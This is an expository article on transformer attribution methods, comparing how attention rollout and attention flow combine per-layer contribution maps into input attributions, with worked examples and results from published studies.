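# Combining layer contributions into an input attribution: multiplication, maximum flow, addition and path integration

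## From layer contributions to input attributions

An input attribution scores each piece of a model's input by how much it contributed to a particular output. The pieces are tokens (words and word fragments) in a language model and patches (small squares of the image) in an image model. If a model labels a restaurant review as negative, an attribution might give high scores to "cold" and "rude" and a score near zero to "ordered". Some methods also give negative scores to tokens that made the output less likely, as Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) point out in *Every Component Is a Lookup*.

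Most of the models in question are transformers, the layered architecture behind today's language models and many image models. Researchers have several ways to estimate what one layer passes from each position to each other position. The harder step is combining these estimates, across twelve layers or a hundred, into one score per input. Some researchers have multiplied the estimates, treated them as pipe capacities and computed the maximum flow, or added them up. Others instead integrate the model's own gradients along a path. These procedures can give different answers about the same output. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey of the wider field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every attribution method makes assumptions and that an attribution is meaningful only relative to them. For the procedures compared here, the assumptions mostly concern how information travels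 through the layers.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer first turns each token or patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then computes a new vector for every position from the previous layer's vectors. The vector at a position after a given layer is that position's representation.

A layer has two blocks. In the attention block, each position i computes attention weights over the positions it can read. The weights are positive and sum to one. The block passes the representation of each position j through a learned matrix, scales the result by the weight that i gives to j, and adds everything up. Several attention heads do this side by side, each with its own weights and its own matrix. The feed-forward block comes second and applies a small nonlinear network to the result. Following Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based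 Language Models*, and leaving out layer normalization (a rescaling of each vector), one layer is

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, x_j W^h, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

Here $x_i$ is the representation at position i, $a^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head h gives to position j, and $W^h$ is that head's matrix. The standalone $x_i$ term in the first equation is the residual connection, which adds the layer's result to the existing representation instead of replacing it. The feed-forward block also has a residual connection.

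The feed-forward block at position i reads only position i. Information therefore moves between positions only through the attention heads, which in a text-generating model read the current and earlier positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out. (In an encoder such as BERT, a language model that reads a whole text at once, they read every position.) This is why a table of positions against positions can summarise a layer. However, the feed-forward block can strengthen or suppress what its position has gathered, which the table may not show at all.

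The model computes its output from the top-layer representation at one position. In a language model, this is usually the last token. Many classifiers instead use an extra position, written [CLS], which corresponds to no word or image patch and collects information from the other positions.

Some recent models depart from these equations. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that frontier language models have adopted designs with several parallel residual streams and learned mixing between them, and *GHC* (2026) puts the usual number of streams at four or fewer. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes hybrids that combine attention with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer moves information along the text without attention weights, so a table built from attention weights would leave out that movement. What follows assumes the standard layer.

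### Why a high position no longer stands for one token

In the first layer, an attention weight on position 5 is a weight on the fifth token. In the second layer, it is a weight on a mixture of the fifth token and every token that position 5 attended to in the first layer. The higher the layer, the less we can infer about a position's content from its number.

A blog post by Abnar gives the example of a six-layer transformer that reads "The key to the cabinets" and has to predict whether the missing verb is singular or plural. In the last layer, the [CLS] position spreads its attention almost evenly, which suggests that every word mattered about equally. But in layer 1 the verb's position attends mostly to "key", and in layer 3 the [CLS] position attends mostly to the verb's position. So "key" has a route to the output through the verb's position, but no single layer's weights show the whole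 route.

The effect also appears across 2,000 test sentences. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared these importance scores with the attention weights of the [CLS] position. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer. In layers two to six it was 0.10, −0.11, −0.09, 0.20 and 0.29, with a wide spread between sentences.

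*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much of the original token remains in each of BERT's representations, using gradients to measure how sensitive each representation is to each input token. After the first layer, the token at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total sensitivity of the representation at that position. This fell to 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the twelfth and last layer. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an even split would give each token less than 2%. A position's own token usually remained the largest single contributor, but in the last two layers some other token contributed more in 30% of cases.

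A token can still be identified after its representation has mixed with others. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from final representations back to input vectors that picked out the right token from its sentence 93% of the time. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models map different texts to different representations, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from hidden activations. But an attribution is meant to measure how much each token contributes to a representation, and a small contribution can be enough to identify a token even when most of the representation comes from elsewhere.

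The same thing happens in image models, sometimes more starkly. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) studies background patches that attract more attention from [CLS] in the final layer of the image model DINOv2-L than any patch of the object does. Treating that layer's attention as an attribution would suggest that the model had recognised the object by its background. Tracing the patches through the layers gives another explanation. Around layers 13 to 15, these patches read heavily from [CLS], which holds information about the whole image, and only around layers 18 to 20 does [CLS] begin to read heavily from them. Blocking the patches from reading [CLS] reduced its later attention to them by about 60%.

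How much of its own content a patch loses depends on the model. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a patch's position in the image from its final representation. In the larger DINOv2-G, it succeeded for 45.5% of ordinary patches but only 7.6% of patches with unusually long vectors. In OpenCLIP-B, it did slightly better on the long-vector patches than on the ordinary ones (8.2% against 6.8%). In PVT-b2, a pyramid-shaped model, it placed all the long-vector patches correctly.

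### Scoring a layer and composing the layers

An attribution method that works through the layers requires two choices. The first is the layer map, a table that records how much each position's representation before a layer contributes to each position's representation after it. The second is the composition rule, which turns the layer maps, or the layers themselves, into a single input attribution. Papers often introduce both under one name, which makes it easy to credit one choice with the effect of the other.

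The simplest layer map is the attention weights, averaged over heads. It has two problems. First, a large weight on a very short vector has almost no effect on the output. Second, Brunner and colleagues proved that once a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights produce exactly the same output from that head, so the map can change without changing the result.

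A second kind of map uses vector norms, that is, lengths. It measures the vector that each position actually adds to the sum, after the weight and the matrix have both acted on it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, compared weights and norms on BERT-base with 992 passages from Wikipedia. For each position in each layer they computed a mixing ratio, the share of the new representation that comes from other positions:

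| What the layer map includes | Mean share from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Vector norms, attention only | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection fixed at one half | 48.6% |
| Vector norms, with the residual connection | 22.3% |
| Vector norms, with the residual connection and layer normalization | 18.8% |

Every row uses the same model and text. In a typical layer, a position keeps almost none of its own input by the first measure and about four fifths by the last. The share that comes from other positions therefore differs by about a factor of five, even before a composition rule is applied. The last row is the most complete account of the attention block, but Kobayashi and colleagues left the feed-forward block out of their analysis. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes a score that covers every component of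 an encoder layer, including the feed-forward block.

Mixing can be heavy overall even when the mixing ratio in each layer is low. If a position keeps 81.2% of itself in each of twelve layers, the part that has never left the position is 0.812 to the twelfth power, or about 8%. This calculation assumes a composition rule in which shares multiply from one layer to the next. Whether they do depends on the model, and we can't determine it from the layer maps alone.

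The published methods differ in their layer maps, in the rule for combining them, or in both. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout and attention flow start from identical layer maps and differ only in how they combine them. GlobEnc multiplies the maps, as rollout does, but uses maps based on norms. ALTI, introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022), also multiplies its maps, but bases them on distances. The output of an attention block is a sum of vectors, one per position (plus constant terms). ALTI gives a vector a higher score the closer it lies to that sum, and a score of zero if its distance from the sum is greater than the sum's length. Unlike a norm, this score depends on the vector's direction.

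Changing the layer maps can affect the attribution considerably, even when the rule for combining them stays the same. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) examines a model that estimates a person's pulse from video of the face, where a sensible attribution should fall on skin. Median skin coverage was 0.57 with plain rollout and 0.68 with maps that also weight each position by how much the model's value matrix stretches its vector. Coverage improved in all 141 clips.

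Another way to score attention is to multiply each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to it, so that a weight counts only as far as the output depends on it. *Learning to Explain* (2026) treats these gradient-weighted scores separately from the rules that aggregate attention across layers, but comparisons in practice often change both at once. For example, *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) compares gradient-weighted attention from the final layer with a rollout of unweighted attention through all layers. If one does better, this comparison alone cannot show whether the gradients or the aggregation across layers made the difference.

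### A network small enough to work by hand

To compare composition rules fairly, one has to hold the layer maps fixed. The following network does that. It has three inputs, A, B and C, then three middle nodes, m1, m2 and m3, which sit at the same three positions, and one output node, o. The first layer map is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **m1** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **m2** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
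| **m3** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

and the second has a single row:

| | m1 | m2 | m3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each row sums to one, and the weights already include the residual connections. Node m1 takes half of its content from A, its own position. Node m2 sits at B's position but takes only 0.3 from B and 0.7 from C, so, as in the problem described above, reading o's attention to m2 as attention to B would be mostly wrong. Norm-based maps can produce this row, but a map that fixes the residual connection at one half cannot, because every position would then keep at least 0.5 of itself. In RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found mixing ratios as high as 73.4%, although the average was 16.2%.

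The attributions depend on the paths as well as the weights. A reaches o only through m1. B and C each have three paths to o, one through each middle node, and each of these paths shares its final link with a path from another input. The rules treat shared links differently.

Attention rollout multiplies the layer maps to find the share of o that arrives from each input. Attention flow treats the weights as capacities and finds how much could arrive from one input if no other input used the network. Vector decomposition adds up vectors carried through the layers, while map summation adds up one attribution map per layer. Integrated gradients measures how the output changes along a path from a baseline, which is a reference input such as a vector of zeros, to the actual input.

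## Multiplying the layers: attention rollout

Attention rollout treats each attention weight as the share of a position's content that comes from a given position in the layer below. If [CLS] gets half of its content from position 5 in one layer, and position 5 got a fifth of its content from token 2 in the layer below, then a tenth of [CLS]'s content comes from token 2 by that route. Token 2's attribution is the sum over all such routes.

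### From one layer to a product

Abnar and Zuidema start from the attention block and leave out its learned matrices. Let $V_l$ hold the representations before a layer, one row per position, and let $W$ be the table of attention weights, averaged over heads. The residual connection adds the old representations to the new mixture, so

$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l = (W + I)\,V_l.$$

The identity matrix $I$, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, stands for each position keeping what it already held. Each row of $W$ sums to one, so each row of $W + I$ sums to two. Halving everything gives a layer map whose rows again sum to one:

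$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I.$$

Rollout then multiplies these maps from the bottom layer to the top:

$$\tilde{A}_1 = A_1, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tilde{A}_L = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1.$$

Row i of the final table is the input attribution for position i. For a classifier that reads [CLS], only the [CLS] row matters.

Each entry of this product is a sum over paths. A path passes through one position in every layer between the input and the output, and its weight is the product of the weights along its links. In a text of 58 tokens and a model of twelve layers, about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ paths lead from a given input to a given output. Matrix multiplication sums over all of them without listing them, and the computation for one output grows only with the depth times the square of the number of tokens.

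The small network from the previous section has few enough paths to list. Its weights already include the residual connections, so we don't need to add half the identity matrix.

| Input | Through m1 | Through m2 | Through m3 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.46 |

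Rollout ranks C first, although A has the strongest single path in the network. It adds up the strengths of all of an input's paths, so three moderate paths can outweigh one strong one.

With this rule, the attributions always sum to one, because multiplying tables whose rows sum to one gives another such table. One input's attribution can therefore rise only if another's falls. The total is one however confident the model is, so rollout does not satisfy completeness, the property that attributions add up to the model's output or to its change from a baseline. Attributions also cannot be negative, so rollout does not distinguish tokens that counted against the answer from tokens that counted for it.

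### What the product takes for granted

The derivation treats attention weights as proportions, which would be right if all the vectors that a position reads were equally long and the learned matrices left their lengths alone. It also gives the residual connection exactly half of each layer. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, tested both assumptions while keeping the product rule fixed. They trained BERT-base on three classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and hate speech (HateXplain). They then built several kinds of layer map, multiplied each kind through all twelve layers, and compared the [CLS] row with a gradient-based score. That score multiplies each token's input vector by the gradient of the output with respect to it and takes the length of the result. The average rank correlations were:

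| Layer map | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, no residual | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, residual fixed at half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector norms, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector norms, residual fixed at half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector norms, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
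| The same, with the first layer normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both layer normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The original rollout, in the second row, ranks tokens in an order almost unrelated to the gradients' order, and on SST-2 the correlation is weakly negative. Replacing weights with norms raises the correlation a great deal. Replacing the fixed half with a measured share also raises it, by between 0.32 and 0.43 when attention weights are used alone. The gradient score is itself an attribution method with its own assumptions, so these numbers measure agreement between two methods and don't show which is right. But every row uses the same model and the same product, so the differences between rows come from the layer maps.

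The fixed half is far off because the attention block usually adds a fairly short vector to a long one, as Kobayashi and colleagues found when they measured mixing ratios. The error compounds with each layer. After twelve layers, about 8% of a position's content would never have left that position at the measured ratio, but only about 0.03% at the ratio rollout assumes. Rollout therefore overstates how thoroughly the tokens have mixed by the top of the model.

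The product also requires each representation to be a linear mix of the inputs. An attention block computes a linear mix if we hold the attention weights fixed, but the model computes those weights from the representations. A token can therefore affect the output by changing where another position attends, without passing on any of its own content, and rollout does not count this effect.

The feed-forward block is not linear, so *GlobEnc* leaves it out of the layer map, except for its effect on the scale used by the second layer normalization. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Map* (2023) extends the norm-based maps to cover this block, using integrated gradients for the nonlinear part. Its experiments on masked and causal language models show that feed-forward blocks change how much a representation draws on its context.

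The remaining assumption is that one number per link is enough. In the worked network, A supplies half of m1, and m1 supplies 0.6 of o. The product 0.30 is correct only if the next layer passes on A's half of m1 as strongly as the parts from B and C. But m1 is a vector, and the next layer's matrix can pass some directions and suppress others. If A's part of m1 lies entirely in a suppressed direction, nothing from A reaches o, even though both link weights may be unchanged. Measuring each link more accurately would not reveal this, because the error comes from how the two links combine. Vector decomposition avoids the problem by carrying the vectors themselves through the layers.

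### Better layer maps under the same rule

Several methods still have this last limitation but improve the numbers that go into the product. GlobEnc can include both layer normalizations exactly, because each becomes a linear operation once we know the mean and standard deviation it used.

Adding a component to the layer map can make it less accurate. Including only the first layer normalization lowered the correlation on SST-2 from 0.73 to −0.21, and adding the second raised it to 0.77. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few dimensions have unusually large weights in both normalizations, and that these weights tend to be opposites. They suspect that the effects of the two normalizations partly cancel, so that a map with only one of them is worse than a map with neither.

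The same experiments give some support to multiplying the layers. Modarressi and colleagues compared the [CLS] row of single GlobEnc maps with the [CLS] row of the product. On SST-2, the last layer's map reached a correlation of 0.41, and the product of all twelve reached 0.77. The correlation rose mostly over the first few layers and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that BERT identifies the decisive tokens in those layers.

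ALTI, the distance-based method from the previous section, starts from two objections to norms. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the representations in these models all point in roughly similar directions, while the vectors that an attention block adds together are much more spread out, especially in the early layers. A long vector may therefore point away from the sum it belongs to. They also note that a few dimensions take very large values, and a Euclidean norm squares each value, so those dimensions dominate it. If $T_i(x_j)$ is the vector that position j adds to the result $y_i$, ALTI scores the link as

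$$c_{ij} \propto \max\bigl(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\bigr),$$

where the norm adds up absolute values instead of squares, and each row is rescaled to sum to one.

To compare methods, Ferrando and colleagues removed the top-ranked tokens, up to half of the text, and averaged the drop in the probability of BERT's prediction. On SST-2 the drop was 0.074 for rollout, 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.317 for ALTI. On the longer IMDB film reviews it was 0.090, 0.207 and 0.308. All three methods multiply their layer maps, so again they differ only in the maps.

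Most of ALTI's improvement over the norm-based map of Kobayashi and colleagues comes from measuring closeness to the sum, and little comes from the choice of norm. ALTI still reached 0.300 on SST-2 with Euclidean distances, while the norm-based map reached 0.134. Adding the second layer normalization to ALTI made almost no difference, although it had a large effect on GlobEnc.

None of these maps depends on which answer we ask about. If an image model gives high scores to both "cat" and "dog", rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI produce a single attribution for the two. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, bring the answer in through gradients. For an output score $y_t$, such as the score for "cat", their layer map is

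$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } \left(\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A} \odot A\right)^{+},$$

where $A$ is here a head's raw attention table and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The plus sign sets negative entries to zero. The accumulated table $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it by

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R.$$

This looks like addition, but $R + \bar{A}R$ equals $(I + \bar{A})R$. After all the layers, the result is therefore

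$$R = (I + \bar{A}_L)(I + \bar{A}_{L-1}) \cdots (I + \bar{A}_1),$$

a product with the same form as rollout's. The difference lies in the weighting. Rollout gives the identity and the attention weights half each. Here the identity has a weight of one, and the gradients set the scale of everything else. Rows no longer sum to one, so the total is free to vary.

Multiplying out the brackets gives the identity, plus every single map, plus every product of two maps from different layers, and so on. Chefer and colleagues remark that the entries accumulated from the maps are typically small because the maps are multiplied by gradients. If each row of $\bar{A}$ sums to about 0.01, then in a twelve-layer model the single maps contribute 0.12 in total and the products of two maps contribute 0.0066, so the method comes close to adding the maps even though it is written as a product. If the rows sum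 to 0.1, the figures are 1.2 and 0.66, and paths through more than one map matter.

The assumption of equal halves returns for models that process text and images in separate streams and use cross-attention layers to let each stream attend to the other. For these layers, Chefer and colleagues rescale each row of the accumulated attention to sum to one before adding the identity, so that a token's own content and its context count equally.

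Their main complaint about rollout is that it adds up relevance where positive and negative contributions should cancel. Setting negative entries to zero keeps evidence against an answer from appearing as evidence for it, but the contributions still don't cancel, because a zero entry can't offset anything.

### What depth does to the product

Because rollout's rows are non-negative and sum to one, we can view the product as a random walk. The walk starts at an output position in the top layer and moves down one layer at a time, with the weights as the probabilities of moving to each position, until it reaches the input. An input's attribution is the probability that the walk ends there. The walk is a Markov chain, so where it ends tends to depend less on where it started as the number of layers grows.

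The worked network already shows this if we give it a second output, o′, that reads the middle nodes with weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 instead of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution for o | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Attribution for o′ | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

The two sets of weights on the middle nodes differ by 0.4 of the total, which is how much we would have to move to turn the first into the second. The two attributions differ by only 0.2, so one layer has halved the difference between the two outputs.

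The Dobrushin coefficient measures how strongly a map does this. For a map $P$ whose rows sum to one, it is

$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j \lvert P_{ij} - P_{kj} \rvert,$$

the largest share that we would have to move to turn one row into another. It is zero if all rows are identical and one if some two rows have nothing in common. In the network's first layer map, the rows for m1 and m2 differ by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, which gives a coefficient of 0.5. That is the factor by which the difference between o and o′ shrank. In general, the coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients.

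Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured the coefficient in models that estimate a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable. They trained models with between 3 and 20 layers, three times at each depth, and averaged the rollout tables over the test set. The last column below, which is not from their paper, gives one half raised to the number of layers.

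| Layers | Dobrushin coefficient | One half to the power of the depth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

At 3 layers, the averaged attributions for two positions can differ by as much as 17% of the total. At 11 layers they differ by less than 0.1%, and at 20 layers they are practically identical, so rollout gives the same explanation for what different positions hold. The models' accuracy hardly changed with depth, with the share of variance explained staying between 0.686 and 0.698.

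The last column suggests that the fixed residual weight accounts for most of the speed at which the rows grow alike. Rollout gives the identity matrix a weight of one half. If every position had the same attention weights, two rows would differ only through that matrix, so each layer would halve the difference. The measured coefficients are only 1.4 to 1.6 times as large as this halving predicts. Under the same assumption, a residual weight of 0.8 would leave about 1% of the difference after 20 layers, instead of about one part in a million.

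It isn't a mathematical necessity that they grow alike. Biccari and colleagues derive the bound

$$\kappa(\tilde{A}_L) \le 2^{-L} \prod_{l=1}^{L} \bigl(1 + \kappa(W_l)\bigr),$$

which need not approach zero. If positions in the higher layers attend almost only to themselves, each $\kappa(W_l)$ is close to one and the bound hardly falls. The decay is thus something they observed in trained models, and their models handle tables of measurements, so the figures may not carry over to language or images. They also show that a single layer can't shrink the differences by much more than half, because half of each map is the identity.

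The row on which all the outputs converge can still favour some inputs. Making it uniform would require moving roughly 7% of the total in the trained models, compared with about 1% in models with random weights. A deep rollout can therefore rank the inputs, but the ranking reflects the network's general pattern of attention on that input and reveals little about any particular output position. Even for a classifier with one [CLS] output, if the rows have converged, the attribution would have been nearly the same had the classifier read another position.

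### Causal models and the first token

In a text-generating model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the first token attends only to itself. A random walk that reaches the first token stays there, and walks from every other position move towards it. Multiplying the layers therefore steadily shifts attribution to the start of the text, regardless of the text's content.

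Take three tokens, where each position attends equally to every position it can read. With a residual weight of one half, the attribution for the last position after one layer is one sixth, one sixth and two thirds. Greater depth changes it as follows:

| Residual weight | Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 61% | 21% | 18% |
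| 0.8 | 48 | 99% | 1% | 0.1% |

Abnar and Zuidema tested their method only on models without a causal mask and warned that it would be biased towards the first tokens in text generators. They suggested first normalizing the weights according to how many tokens each position can attend to.

The most detailed account of this drift is by Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. In 2025 Wu and colleagues had proved that without residual connections, attention accumulated over more and more layers must end up entirely on the first token. Deep language models don't behave like this, and Wu and colleagues left the discrepancy as an open problem. Herasimchyk and colleagues replace rollout's fixed half with a weight that can differ from layer to layer:

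$$R_t = (1 - \lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A_t.$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the share that attention contributes in layer t, and $A_t$ is a table whose rows sum to one. They prove that the result depends on the sum of the $\lambda_t$, provided that the model's weights stay within certain bounds. If the sum stays finite as layers are added, every position keeps some of its own content at any depth. If the sum grows without limit, all of the attribution ends up on the first token. Any constant share makes the sum grow without limit, so rollout, which fixes the share at one half, must collapse onto the first token. A constant share of 0.2 leads to the same collapse after more layers.

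They show that, at realistic depths, the causal mask moves attribution towards early tokens, while residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens keep it near the end of the text. In the models they studied, the balance of these effects gives a U-shaped profile in which the first and last tokens count for more than those in the middle.

They then compared three versions of rollout with measured influence in ten language models, with between 3 billion and 176 billion parameters and between 28 and 80 layers. The measure of influence was the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to each input vector, averaged over many texts of 256 tokens from each of three collections. The versions differed only in $\lambda_t$: one for attention alone, one half as in rollout, or a value calculated from each layer's vectors,

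$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert X_t \rVert + \lVert \text{Attn}_t \rVert - \lVert X_{t-1} \rVert}{2\,\lVert X_t \rVert}.$$

In this formula, $X_{t-1}$ and $X_t$ are the representations before and after the attention block, and $\text{Attn}_t$ is what the block adds. The formula splits the length of the sum between $X_{t-1}$ and $\text{Attn}_t$, taking into account whether they reinforce or oppose each other.

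They scored each version by how far its attribution would have to move along the text, on average, to match the measured profile. Zero is a perfect match, and one means moving everything from one end of the text to the other. Across the 30 combinations of model and collection, the mean distance was 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with the fixed half and 0.09 with the measured share. In these models, including the residual connection at the wrong size was hardly better than leaving it out.

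The comparison uses average profiles over positions, so it tests where in a text attribution falls, not whether it falls on the right word. For half of the models, the tables $A_t$ contain only the causal mask and the models' distance penalties, with no information about the words. The other models use an average of ALTI-style scores. The version with the fixed half is therefore not quite the original rollout, which uses each text's attention weights.

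The result does not depend on measuring influence with gradients. When Herasimchyk and colleagues set one input vector at a time to zero and recorded the change in the predicted token's score, the mean distances were 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10. The two measures of influence differed from each other by 0.06, so 0.10 is close to the best match one could expect.

The result depends on how one measures the residual share. A simpler formula, which divides the length of the attention block's vector by the summed lengths of that vector and the old representation, gave a mean distance of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the formula above. In the largest Qwen2.5 model, which has 80 layers, the simpler formula gave 0.48 and the formula above gave 0.12.

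The fixed half also did less badly in some models on longer texts. With 2,048 tokens, its distance for the 30-layer BLOOM model was 0.15, almost the same as the 0.14 for the measured share. For the 70-layer BLOOM model, the distances were 0.49 and 0.16, which is consistent with the error growing with depth.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also changed the balance directly by multiplying the output of every attention block in six models by 0.8 or 1.2. They used the original layer maps to predict how influence would move between the beginning and the end of the text. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to rule out zero. The predicted sizes were less accurate. For MPT-7B with weaker attention, they predicted that the last 26 tokens would gain 8.9 percentage points of influence, but the measured gain was 1.6. They attribute such gaps to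 the later layers, which compute new attention weights when their inputs change, while the product of the original maps keeps the old ones.

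## Maximum flow: treating attention as capacity

Attention flow treats an attention weight of 0.2 as the most that a link can carry, like the capacity of a pipe, whereas attention rollout treats it as a share of content. Attention flow then computes how much could travel from an input to the output. Abnar and Zuidema describe the flow score as the maximum possibility for a token's identity to reach the higher layers.

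### Flow networks and minimum cuts

A flow network consists of nodes joined by one-way links. One node is the source, another is the sink, and each link $e$ has a capacity $c_e$. A flow sends an amount $f_e \ge 0$ over each link, subject to two constraints, given here as in *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and b-Matching Games* (2024):

$$f_e \le c_e \ \text{ for every link}, \qquad \sum_{e \text{ into } v} f_e = \sum_{e \text{ out of } v} f_e \ \text{ for every node } v \text{ except source and sink}.$$

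The capacity constraint, on the left, keeps the flow through each link within its limit. Conservation, on the right, requires a node to pass on exactly what it receives. The value of a flow is the amount that leaves the source, which equals the amount that arrives at the sink. A maximum flow has the largest possible value.

To score an input, Abnar and Zuidema put that input at one end of the network and the output position at the other, use the entries of the layer maps as capacities, and compute the maximum flow between the two. They then do the same for the next input. (They run the flow from the output down to the input, but the value is the same in either direction.)

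The weights do not obey conservation. In the worked network, the weights into m2 total 1.0, but o takes only 0.2 from m2. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) traces attention to decide how much credit each token deserves when a language model learns by reinforcement. It treats this lack of conservation as a serious defect of raw attention weights, because much of the attention goes to filler tokens and formatting markers on routes that end before they reach the answer. It therefore reweights the links towards the answer until conservation holds. Attention flow does not need to change the weights, because a link may carry less than its capacity.

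A path can carry only as much as its narrowest link. The link from A to m1 has capacity 0.5 and the link from m1 to o has capacity 0.6, so 0.5 gets through. Rollout multiplies the two and gets 0.30. Paths that have no link in common can all run at full capacity, so their amounts add up. Paths that overlap have to share the capacity of the common links. In the worked network, the paths of any single input never overlap, so we can add their narrowest links:

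| Input | Through m1 | Through m2 | Through m3 | Attention flow | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | min(0.5, 0.6) = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| B | min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.2 | min(0.3, 0.2) = 0.2 | min(0.3, 0.2) = 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| C | min(0.3, 0.6) = 0.3 | min(0.7, 0.2) = 0.2 | min(0.7, 0.2) = 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.46 |

C still ranks first, but A and B swap places. B's path through m2 has two fairly narrow links, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying them gives 0.06, while the narrowest-link rule gives 0.2. Attention flow therefore favors inputs with several modest routes more than rollout does.

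In deeper networks the paths overlap, so an algorithm has to divide each link's capacity among them. The classic method finds any path with spare capacity, sends as much flow along it as the narrowest link allows, and repeats, rerouting earlier flow where that lets more through. It stops when no path has spare capacity.

A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no route from source to sink. All flow must cross the cut, so no flow can exceed the cut's total capacity. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the minimum cut, which is the cut with the smallest capacity. For B, the minimum cut is the link from B to m1 and the links from m2 and m3 to o, with a total capacity of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6.

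The minimum cut also shows which weights determine a score. The link from B to m2 is not in the cut, and its weight could be anything between 0.2 and 1 without changing B's score. Under rollout, every weight on every path from B affects its score.

### Why the score is never below rollout's

Suppose we send along each path from an input s to the output o exactly the amount that rollout gives to that path, the product of its weights. Conservation holds, because whatever enters a node along a path leaves it along the same path. The load on a link from u to v with weight w is

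$$r(s \to u) \times w \times r(v \to o),$$

where $r(s \to u)$ is the total weight of all paths from s to u, and $r(v \to o)$ is the total weight of all paths from v to o. Both totals are entries in products of layer maps whose rows sum to one, so neither can exceed one, and the load cannot exceed w. Rollout's path weights are therefore a permissible flow, and its value is the rollout score. The maximum flow is at least as large.

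An input's attention flow score cannot exceed 1, because the links into the output form a cut and their weights sum to 1. Rollout scores sum to 1 across all inputs, whereas attention flow applies this limit to each input separately.

As a result, scores tend to bunch together at the top. For example, if ten tokens all attend equally to one another and the residual connection is fixed at one half, then after two layers the output position's own token has a flow of 1 and every other token has 0.5. After three layers the others have 0.95, and after four all ten have 1. Abnar and Zuidema saw a milder form of this in their trained model. Attention flow spread its weight over the most attended tokens without sharp distinctions between them, while rollout gave more focused patterns.

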